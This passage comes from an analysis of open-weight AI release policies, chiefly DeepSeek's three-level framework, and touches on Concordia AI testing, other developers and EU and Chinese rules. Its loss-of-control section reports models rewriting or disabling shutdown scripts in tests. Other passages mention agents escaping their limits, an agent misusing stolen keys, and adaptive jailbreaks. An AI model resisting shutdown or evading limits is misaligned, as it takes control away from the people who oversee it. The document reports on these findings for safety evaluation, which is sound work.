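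Decoy systems can record what attackers do without help from the company hosting the attackers' model. Amazon runs a worldwide decoy network called MadPot. Infobae's *AWS advierte que ataques contra sistemas de IA crecieron 800%* (2026) describes a recorded intrusion in which an agent tested stolen cloud credentials in under 10 seconds and carried out 94 actions in 12.7 minutes. Decoys show what attackers try and how fast they work, whether the model is open or closed, but they often don't show which model was used. They also provide little evidence about crimes that don't involve breaking into computers.

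### Measuring how well society copes

Better records of misuse would still leave out how well potential victims can protect themselves. For hacking, one useful measure is time to patch, which is how long organisations take to install a patch once it is available. This has to be compared with how quickly attackers act. SiliconANGLE reports CrowdStrike's finding that, between January and June 2026, attackers started using a publicly demonstrated exploit within 48 hours in 88 percent of cases.

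As a simple model, suppose that organisations install a repair at a constant rate and that half of them have done so after m days. The share still exposed after t days is then

2^(−t/m).

If half the organisations install the repair within 14 days, about 91 percent are still exposed after 48 hours, compared with 25 percent if half install it within one day. A developer who argues that defenders can cope with a new hacking model could support that argument with real figures of this kind, collected before and after release.

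Average patching times can hide the systems that matter most. The FBI says ARTEX is particularly good at exploiting neglected systems, such as supplier portals and old services. A company might patch its main website within a day but take months to patch these. Measures of resilience should therefore report the slowest systems separately and include those belonging to suppliers and small organisations.

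Patching also doesn't help against stolen credentials. In one of Vapor Panda's attacks, the operator gave the agent keys that someone had exported from a Greek government mail server in 2022, and Help Net Security reports that the keys had probably not changed since. The agent used them to pose as an administrator and read people's mail. The time organisations take to replace leaked keys would be another useful measure, and fairly easy to collect, because an organisation can check the age of its own keys without knowing anything about the attacker or the model.

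## Published release conditions and how practice is changing

Several developers have begun to publish the conditions on which they will release a model's weights. Only later releases can show whether they keep to those conditions. Chinese developers have so far published few safety test results. In October 2026 SemiAnalysis, a research firm, counted 857 models that nine leading Chinese AI companies had released in recent years and found published safety test results for only 3.6 percent (about 31 models). Many of the rest may have been too weak to worry about, but readers can't check that without published results.

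### DeepSeek's three levels

On 3 December 2026 DeepSeek published a 12-page summary of its policy on systemic risk. ChinaTechNews' *DeepSeek Isn't Ditching Open-Source AI* (2026) reports that the company will decide separately whether to host a model and whether to publish its weights, so a model approved for hosting may not be approved for weight release. The policy covers cyberattacks, chemical and biological threats, harmful manipulation (such as large-scale deception), and loss of control, which includes models that copy or improve themselves. Exame (2026) points out that the policy doesn't withhold any particular model.

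In each area, DeepSeek compares a new model with the strongest model anyone can download and with the leading closed models. The result determines the conditions for publishing the weights.

| Level | The model's ability in the risk area | Conditions for publishing the weights |
|---|---|---|
| L1 | Below the strongest open-weight model | Pass the standard safety tests |
| L2 | At or above the strongest open-weight model, but below the leading closed ones | Red-line analysis; mitigations, preferably ones that survive release; tests without service filters; consideration of a staged release; approval by an ethics committee |
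| L3 | At or above the leading closed models | Committee approval, and a red-line analysis that finds a documented margin of safety |

A red line is a level of risk that DeepSeek considers unacceptable, and the analysis estimates how close the model comes to that line once mitigations are in place. TechNode's *DeepSeek sets safety conditions for releasing its most capable model weights* (2026) explains that each area gets its own level, regardless of the model's overall ranking. A mediocre model could therefore be L1 in three areas and L3 in hacking.

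According to 程 (2026), in *刚刚，DeepSeek改写规则！不是所有模型都能开源*, DeepSeek plans to have its testers ask what a model can do, whether it tends to do it, and whether the safeguards available in that release channel reduce the risk enough. They then record how severe and how likely each harm is, how uncertain the estimate is and why, how much risk the release adds, and how much it contributes to the cumulative total. If the remaining risk is unacceptable, DeepSeek can pause the release, choose another version of the model or remove the dangerous capability, according to 凤凰网科技's *DeepSeek披露AI系统性风险管理政策，设模型开源红线* (2026).

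The second of those questions matters less for open weights than for a hosted service. DeepSeek distinguishes a model's ability to deceive people from its inclination to do so. Someone who downloads the weights can train the inclination into the model, so a developer deciding whether to publish should rely little on a finding that the model lacks it.

Recording the cumulative total is an improvement on the many policies that consider only what one release adds. But the levels are relative to the best existing models, so a model's level can change when others improve. As an invented example, suppose the best open model scores 40 on a hacking test and the best closed model scores 70. A new model that scores 70 is L3. If the best closed model scores 90 six months later, the same new model becomes L2 and no longer needs a documented margin, although it is exactly as dangerous as before. If DeepSeek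 then publishes it, 70 becomes the open-weight reference, and every later model that scores below 70 is L1.

The red-line analysis is meant to catch this problem at L2, because it compares the model with a fixed limit. The policy doesn't call for this analysis at L1, which is reasonable only if the new model gives an attacker no advantage over the stronger public model, such as a lower price or easier retraining.

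### Who checks the margin

DeepSeek checks its own margin through an ethics committee, which must approve the weights of any model at L2 or above. The committee has at least seven members, drawn from the company's management and its safety, legal, policy, model, product and operations teams. 刘 (2026), in *DeepSeek发布AI风险管理政策，最强模型开源将面临更严审核*, adds that it has a chair and two vice-chairs and invites outside experts when it sees a need. DeepSeek also promises to keep the people who test a model separate from those who manage its release. This gives the testers some protection from pressure to meet a launch date, but both groups still answer to the same company.

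The policy requires DeepSeek to document the margin internally, and ChinaTechNews reports no commitment to publish the full analysis. In the model card, DeepSeek will state that it has carried out the evaluation, summarize the results, including any from outside testers, and give the reasons for its decision. Outsiders won't necessarily be able to check from this whether the margin exists.

The policy sets no numerical limits and relies on expert judgement instead. That is understandable when nobody knows how a test score translates into a chance of harm, but it leaves room for a margin that is smaller than the error in the test. Suppose DeepSeek drew a red line at 50 percent on a test of dangerous laboratory skills, and a model answered 23 of 60 questions correctly, or 38 percent. The 95 percent interval is

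38 ± 1.96 × 100 × √(0.38 × 0.62/60) ≈ 38 ± 12 points.

The upper end reaches the red line, so the apparent 12-point margin could be zero. Retraining might then raise the score further. To verify a margin, an outsider would need to know the red line, the score after the strongest attack, the number of questions and the allowance for better attacks later. DeepSeek could give most of this to an independent reviewer without publishing anything that would help an attacker.

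Before publishing weights, DeepSeek will remove the filters that surround its hosted model and test again in all four areas. This is the right starting point, but it covers only the weakest attacker because the model keeps its refusal training. OpenAI also tried to fine-tune gpt-oss into a more dangerous model, but the published accounts of DeepSeek's policy mention no such attempt.

### An outside test of DeepSeek V4 Pro

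A week before the policy appeared, Concordia AI published a test that DeepSeek had commissioned. Its *DeepSeek V4 Pro 0813 Systemic Risk Assessment* (2026) states that DeepSeek had no power to review, revise or veto the findings, and that the two had agreed in advance on a fee that did not depend on the results. These terms are good, and better than the ones METR worked under when it reviewed OpenAI's method, since METR needed OpenAI's approval to publish.

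Concordia AI compared V4 Pro with its April predecessor and with GLM-5.3, Kimi K3 and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. V4 Pro was less capable than the best open and closed models in all five areas of dangerous capability tested. It could help a user find and exploit software flaws but couldn't carry out a complete attack on a live target by itself. Under DeepSeek's new policy, these results would probably place V4 Pro at L1, the level with the fewest conditions, in every area.

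The other findings show that an L1 rating gives little reassurance. V4 Pro beat human experts' baselines on some biology tests and might reduce the knowledge a person needs for certain dual-use laboratory work. When attackers adapted their jailbreaks to the model, its safety scores fell by about 40 to 65 points out of 100. Service guardrails recovered 18 to 47 points, with the largest gain in biology, but a downloaded copy doesn't have them. Concordia AI concludes that weaker capabilities don't necessarily mean a lower risk in use.

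The assessment has two weaknesses as a model for later tests. It came out in late November but covers a version from August, so it couldn't have informed that release. The testers also only sent requests through DeepSeek's API, while the framework that Concordia AI itself wrote with Z.AI calls for tests with tampered weights. By that standard, DeepSeek's best outside evidence is incomplete.

Concordia AI tested the model, co-wrote the general framework whose red-line categories DeepSeek's policy refers to, and has a formal cooperation agreement with the company, according to Báo Mới's *DeepSeek lo ngại nguy cơ mất kiểm soát mô hình AI*. None of this suggests that Concordia AI softened its findings, some of which are unflattering, but a second tester without those ties would strengthen the evidence.

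### What Concordia AI and Z.AI recommend

The Concordia AI and Z.AI framework is written as advice to developers in general, so unlike DeepSeek's policy it doesn't bind anyone, even Z.AI. It is more thorough about why an open-weight model needs stricter treatment. Tse and colleagues set a model's risk threshold by judging four dimensions together:

- Deployment environment: where and under what rules people run the model. A hosting company can hold this steady, but published weights end up in hospitals, hobby projects and countries with no relevant law.
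- Threat source: who or what could cause harm, from malicious users to operating errors. Publication exposes the model to every kind of attacker at once.
- Enabling capability: the most that a well-resourced person could get out of the weights, including by retraining them.
- Societal resilience: how much harm a society can prevent or recover from.

A model crosses the threshold when the first three together exceed what the fourth can absorb. Because publishing a model worsens the first two, the same capability should trigger stricter measures sooner in an open model than in a hosted one. Tse and colleagues say the triggers could be raised again later if the user community proves good at spotting threats.

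Resilience is the most useful addition and the hardest to apply. DeepSeek can compare its new model's score with an old one's on the same test, but no comparable test exists for a country's readiness. The framework also includes no method for weighing good DNA screening in one place against none in another.

Its steps for evaluating a model are more concrete. Before training, the developer should estimate how much more dangerous the model will be without its safeguards. Research cited by Tse and colleagues found that this gap grows with model size. The developer should also test tampered versions before release, and repeat the affected tests after any material change to the training data, the training methods, the tools the model can use or the way it is released. Retesting after a change in the release method would have mattered in several of the cases described earlier, because a model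 that was safe enough behind an API needs a new evaluation when someone proposes to publish it.

The framework places most mitigation before publication. In place of service-level safeguards, Tse and colleagues recommend filtered training data, safeguards that resist retraining, a careful choice of release channel, and detailed documentation. After release, they suggest, hosting sites could check identities and watch for altered copies. They also mention ways of encrypting weights so that a model runs only with permission, but nobody has demonstrated these on a leading model. If a published model turns out to belong in the red zone, the developer can only help others defend themselves.

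Z.AI followed part of this advice with GLM-5.3, which it released in stages. Ding and Anderson report that it also warned organisations about weaknesses in their systems before publishing the weights in August. The warnings are the best example so far of a developer using a delay to strengthen defences, though nobody has published how many of the organisations had fixed the flaws by the time the weights came out.

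### The disagreement about loss of control

DeepSeek counts loss of control among its four risks. Tse and colleagues don't analyse it, because they saw no substantial evidence that publishing weights makes it worse than a closed release does. They promise to add it if such evidence appears. The red lines they adopt from Concordia AI's general framework do include loss of control, but they don't adapt any advice to it.

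Their position has some support. The best-known case of AI agents escaping their limits in 2026, the break-in at Hugging Face, involved closed models under OpenAI's supervision. A model that resists being switched off is also less worrying on a hospital's server, where someone can unplug the machine, than at a company that has given it control of thousands of machines.

Concordia AI later found that V4 Pro, in shutdown tests, rewrote the script that would have turned it off in 40 percent of cases without service guardrails, compared with 12 percent with them. If that result holds, publishing the weights removes a protection against this behaviour. In October, Fangcun AI, a Beijing safety company, found that the smaller DeepSeek V4.1 Flash disabled shutdown software in 39 percent of tests. The share fell to 2 percent when the testers told the model to allow shutdown, so a plain instruction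 may prevent this behaviour more effectively than service guardrails. Anyone who downloads the model can include or omit that instruction.

These numbers shouldn't be given too much weight. Both teams noticed that the models often seemed to recognise that they were being tested, and Concordia AI found that V4 Pro had little ability to copy itself or act secretly for long. Tampering with a script during a test doesn't mean a model is close to escaping human control. But DeepSeek made the better choice by including loss of control in its release policy, because including it takes little effort and a developer that leaves it out won't collect the evidence that would justify adding it.

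### Thinking Machines' stages

DeepSeek specifies the conditions a model must satisfy but mentions staged release only as something to consider at L2. Thinking Machines emphasizes the stages more than the conditions. Under its plan, a model can go first to a small group through an API, then to the public as a monitored service, and eventually become open-weight. Hosted fine-tuning is an intermediate stage.

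Thinking Machines gives each stage of release a purpose. Early access lets defenders find and repair weaknesses before attackers have the model. Vetted defenders who can fine-tune it can build tools such as filters and flaw finders, as the winners of a US government contest in automated security did with another model. Vetted researchers who can inspect its internal workings can learn how its safeguards fail. Monitored public access shows what people try to misuse it for. The company stresses that the sequence doesn't have to end in publication, and that the stages must be quick enough for what defenders learn to stay relevant.

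The plan has no rule for moving from one stage to the next. Thinking Machines admits this and lists the questions it hasn't answered: what evidence should justify the next step, how to deal with uncertainty, which changes in a model's capability or accessibility should halt progress, and how to measure whether society is ready. It has promised a fuller framework with access criteria and stop conditions. Until that framework exists, the company could move at any speed and still be following its plan.

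Inkling didn't test the plan much either, because the case for releasing it rested mainly on a comparison with models already public. The stages will matter when Thinking Machines has a model that no open-weight model can match. A rule borrowed from DeepSeek would fill part of the gap. For example, a model at L2 in any area might have to spend six months as a monitored service, and move to the next stage only if red-teamers working with the weights had failed to push it over a red line. The six months would be arbitrary, but outsiders could at least see whether the company had waited.

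### Moonshot, Tencent and Alibaba

Three other Chinese developers changed what they release in the autumn of 2026, but none has published conditions as detailed as DeepSeek's. Moonshot says it aims not to extend the "absolute frontier of cyber capability" with its open models. Read literally, this is a weak promise, because the most capable models are closed and Moonshot could keep it while releasing an open-weight model far better at hacking than any other. In DeepSeek's terms, Moonshot promises not to release open models in the upper part of L3 and leaves L2 unrestricted.

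Tencent promised to publish Hy4's weights and a system card describing its tests. Báo Mới reports that the company also had two outside firms, Fangcun AI and the Israeli-American start-up Alice, assess the model's risks before its open-weight release. That is more outside testing than most Chinese releases have had, but others can judge either firm's assessment only if its report is public. Fangcun's founder, Xiaojian Li, told Ding and Anderson that removing hacking material from training strikes a good balance between cost and effectiveness but is "not perfect". He is well placed to know, though his firm had also worked for Tencent on Hy4.

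It is only partly clear whether the two companies have kept their promises. Ding and Anderson wrote later in November that Tencent had released Hy4 and that both companies' models had reduced hacking abilities. They don't mention a system card for Hy4 or say whether Moonshot met its own 4 November deadline for releasing the weights of Kimi K3.1 Pro. Downloadable weights would confirm a release, but confirming the rest of the promises would require a document that reports scores.

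Alibaba went further and withheld the weights of its latest flagship Qwen model. This prevents anyone from downloading and altering the full version, which no data filter can do. But Ding and Anderson cite no test result or stated threshold behind the decision, so other developers can't learn from it when a model becomes too dangerous to release. Alibaba still releases the weights of some models, and TechNode reported on 4 December that it had opened the smaller Qwen4-35B-A3B. Withholding the best model while giving away a smaller one is consistent with caution, but it is also a common way to sell software.

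### Which level would Kimi K3.1 Pro get?

Applying DeepSeek's levels to another company's model shows how much the levels leave to judgement. Kimi K3.1 Pro is a good case because Moonshot published its hacking scores with and without data removal. With the data removed, the model still succeeded on 81 percent of tasks.

It is probably L2 in hacking. To be L1, it would have to be weaker than the strongest open-weight model. It did better than Kimi K3, which was ahead of most open models in July, and no published evidence puts it clearly behind GLM-5.3. To be L3, it would have to match the leading closed models. Kimi K3 was far behind them in the British and American tests, so a single update would have to close a very large gap. A developer that wasn't sure should choose the stricter of two plausible levels, which also rules out L1.

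| Missing evidence | What it could change |
|---|---|
| The same hacking tests on K3.1 Pro, GLM-5.3 and DeepSeek V4.1 Flash | A clear loss to either rival would make it L1 |
| The same tests on the leading closed models, without their filters | A match would make it L3 |
| Scores after retraining on the removed security material | A large rise could make it L3, or bring it to a red line at L2 |
| Long attacks on networks with active defenders | Success would count for more than any score on isolated exploits |
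| Results for biology, manipulation and loss of control | Each area has its own level, and any one of them could block the weights |

Hacking involves several skills, so the level in the second row depends on how results across them are combined. GLM-5.3 nearly matched Claude Mythos in Anthropic's test of writing exploits, but it was far behind the leading closed models in Irregular's tests of long attacks. It could be L3 if the best result in any part of the area sets the level, but it is L2 if the average does. DeepSeek needs to say which rule applies, and it should probably use the best result in whichever skill limits real attackers.

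The choice of closed models used for comparison matters just as much. According to ChinaTechNews, DeepSeek compares against the leading closed models accessible through an API. If that excludes models available only to a few vetted organisations, the threshold for L3 is lower and more open models will reach it. This is more cautious, but a company could then change DeepSeek's levels by restricting access to its own model.

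If L2 is right, the evidence Moonshot has published would still not meet DeepSeek's conditions. Removing the training data counts in K3.1 Pro's favour because that mitigation survives release. But Moonshot would have to explain in a red-line analysis why such a high success rate is tolerable even before anyone retrains the model. It would be sensible to keep hosting the model, test a retrained copy, and publish if that copy stays below the red line. The case for waiting would be much weaker if GLM-5.3 proved equally good at the same tasks.

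### OpenAI and Meta

The American companies offer precedents more than rules made for open weights. OpenAI published gpt-oss after its advisers concluded that even the fine-tuned version did not reach its High level. Its Preparedness Framework requires adequate safeguards before the company deploys a model at that level. Because its safeguards for closed models are mostly part of the hosted service, a model at High would be very hard to publish as weights. That gives OpenAI something like a fixed red line, which DeepSeek's levels don't provide. However, OpenAI does not disclose the exact thresholds, which is the problem METR encountered.

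Meta justified releasing its Code World Model by comparing the model's risks with existing ones, a test that gets easier to pass as others publish more models. As Tse and colleagues note, Meta has acknowledged in its Advanced AI Scaling Framework that methods for monitoring open-weight models after release remain underdeveloped. A company that takes this seriously has to do more of its checking before release. Neither precedent shows what OpenAI or Meta would do with an open-weight candidate that was clearly ahead of other models.

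### The industry letter and Anthropic's answer

The July 2026 industry letter against prohibiting open weights claimed that they make safeguards easier to develop and help defenders more than attackers. Dario Amodei of Anthropic disputed both claims.

Both sides have some evidence on safeguards. Thinking Machines says that researchers learned how shallow refusal training is only because they could study open weights directly. Outsiders found the weaknesses of TAR and the other tampering defences in the same way. But these findings show that safeguards fail, and nobody has yet used them to build a safeguard that holds. So open weights have made safeguards easier to understand, which isn't quite what the letter claimed. On defence, the Hugging Face investigation supports the letter and the Vapor Panda campaign counts against it, but neither allows an estimate of the overall balance.

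The two sides are closer on policy than their exchange makes them seem. DeepSeek says it might hold back a model under its own rules, but that would not be a ban on open models. Anthropic can also doubt that openness helps defenders without supporting a ban. Both sides have money at stake. Nvidia, which signed the letter, sells chips to anyone who wants to run a model, and Anthropic sells access to closed models.

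### European and Chinese rules

The EU's AI Act doesn't forbid publishing the weights of a dangerous model. It exempts free and open-source models from some documentation duties, but not if they carry "systemic risk", which the Act presumes once training has used more than 10²⁵ operations. The developer then has the same duties as the developer of a closed model. Tse and colleagues list the main ones in the Act's Code of Practice, a voluntary guide to complying: to evaluate the model, test it against attackers, track and report serious incidents, and protect it from theft. Some of these duties are poorly suited to open-weight models, because a developer can't track incidents involving copies it doesn't know about, and protecting the weights from theft achieves little once anyone can download them.

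The rules for people who alter a model are weaker still. Under the Code, someone who modifies a model becomes responsible for it as a provider if the change significantly affects its generality, capabilities or systemic risk. The European Commission's guidelines suggest judging this by whether the modification used more than a third of the original training computation. The attack on the Deep Ignorance models used about 1/1,800 as many tokens as their training, so it would fall short of that threshold by a factor of about 600. A small company could accidentally make a model much more dangerous and still stay below the threshold, and a criminal wouldn't comply with the rules anyway. Tse and colleagues acknowledge that responsibility for a misused copy remains unsettled.

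China's draft rules would restrict release directly. In October 2026 the Ministry of Commerce proposed banning the export of AI tools that could attack critical infrastructure or government networks or threaten military targets. Ding and Anderson report that language models considered "world-leading" might also face limits on overseas deployment. Weights published on a public website can be downloaded from any country, so the ban would in effect forbid open publication of any model it covers. It could also affect hosted access from abroad, which DeepSeek's levels treat as safer.

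The draft would reward developers for low scores on hacking tests. This is useful if their models really are worse at hacking, but a company that wants to keep exporting also has reason to run short tests with poor tools and few attempts, which make a model look weaker than it is. If the draft becomes law, its effect on safety will depend on who runs the tests and whether the testers retrain the model first.

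### Why developers are becoming more cautious

The change is partly due to law. Chinese companies began advertising reduced hacking abilities around the time of the export proposal, which is mainly about hacking. In September, TC260, China's committee for cybersecurity standards, warned that the most powerful models might get around their protections and resist shutdown. In early November, the country's economic planners said they were speeding up new safety standards. Charles Li of TeamT5 told Ding and Anderson that Beijing increasingly regards hacking abilities as strategic assets. A government with this view may restrict a model because it is valuable, even if the risk of misuse is modest.

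DeepSeek's policy fits that explanation less well, because it covers biology, manipulation and loss of control, which the draft export ban doesn't emphasise. European law may be a better explanation. "Systemic risk" is the AI Act's own term, and the Code of Practice singles out almost the same four risks as DeepSeek. Concordia AI's general framework also covers them, and DeepSeek's policy refers to that framework, so the company could have taken the list from there.

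Safety evidence has played a role too. Moonshot says it removed security data because of what it saw during training, and doing so lowered its score on a benchmark that other companies like to publicize. Data removal also has to happen during training, so Moonshot had probably decided on it before the ministry published its draft in the same month. 刘 reports that Anthropic, which is not an open-weight developer, has also slowed down, postponing training of its next model from November to January to allow more time for safeguards.

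Alibaba is the easiest company to suspect of a commercial motive, because it can charge for access to a flagship model that nobody can download. The effect of commercial interest on DeepSeek is less obvious. DeepSeek built its reputation on free weights under a permissive licence, and withholding its best model would damage that reputation somewhat, which makes the promise a little more credible. But withholding the model would also bring in customers who now run it on their own machines.

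A company's motive for restricting a model matters mostly for predicting what the company will do when that motive weakens. If Moonshot filters its data to satisfy an export rule, it may stop when the rule changes or doesn't apply to a particular release. If Alibaba withholds weights to protect its sales, it may publish them as soon as a competitor releases an equally good model for free, however dangerous both models are. A company acting on safety evidence should hold a model back even when publication is legal and a rival is gaining customers. 刘 doubts that voluntary promises will hold when safety and profit conflict, and no developer has yet had to choose between the two in public with a model it had rated L3.
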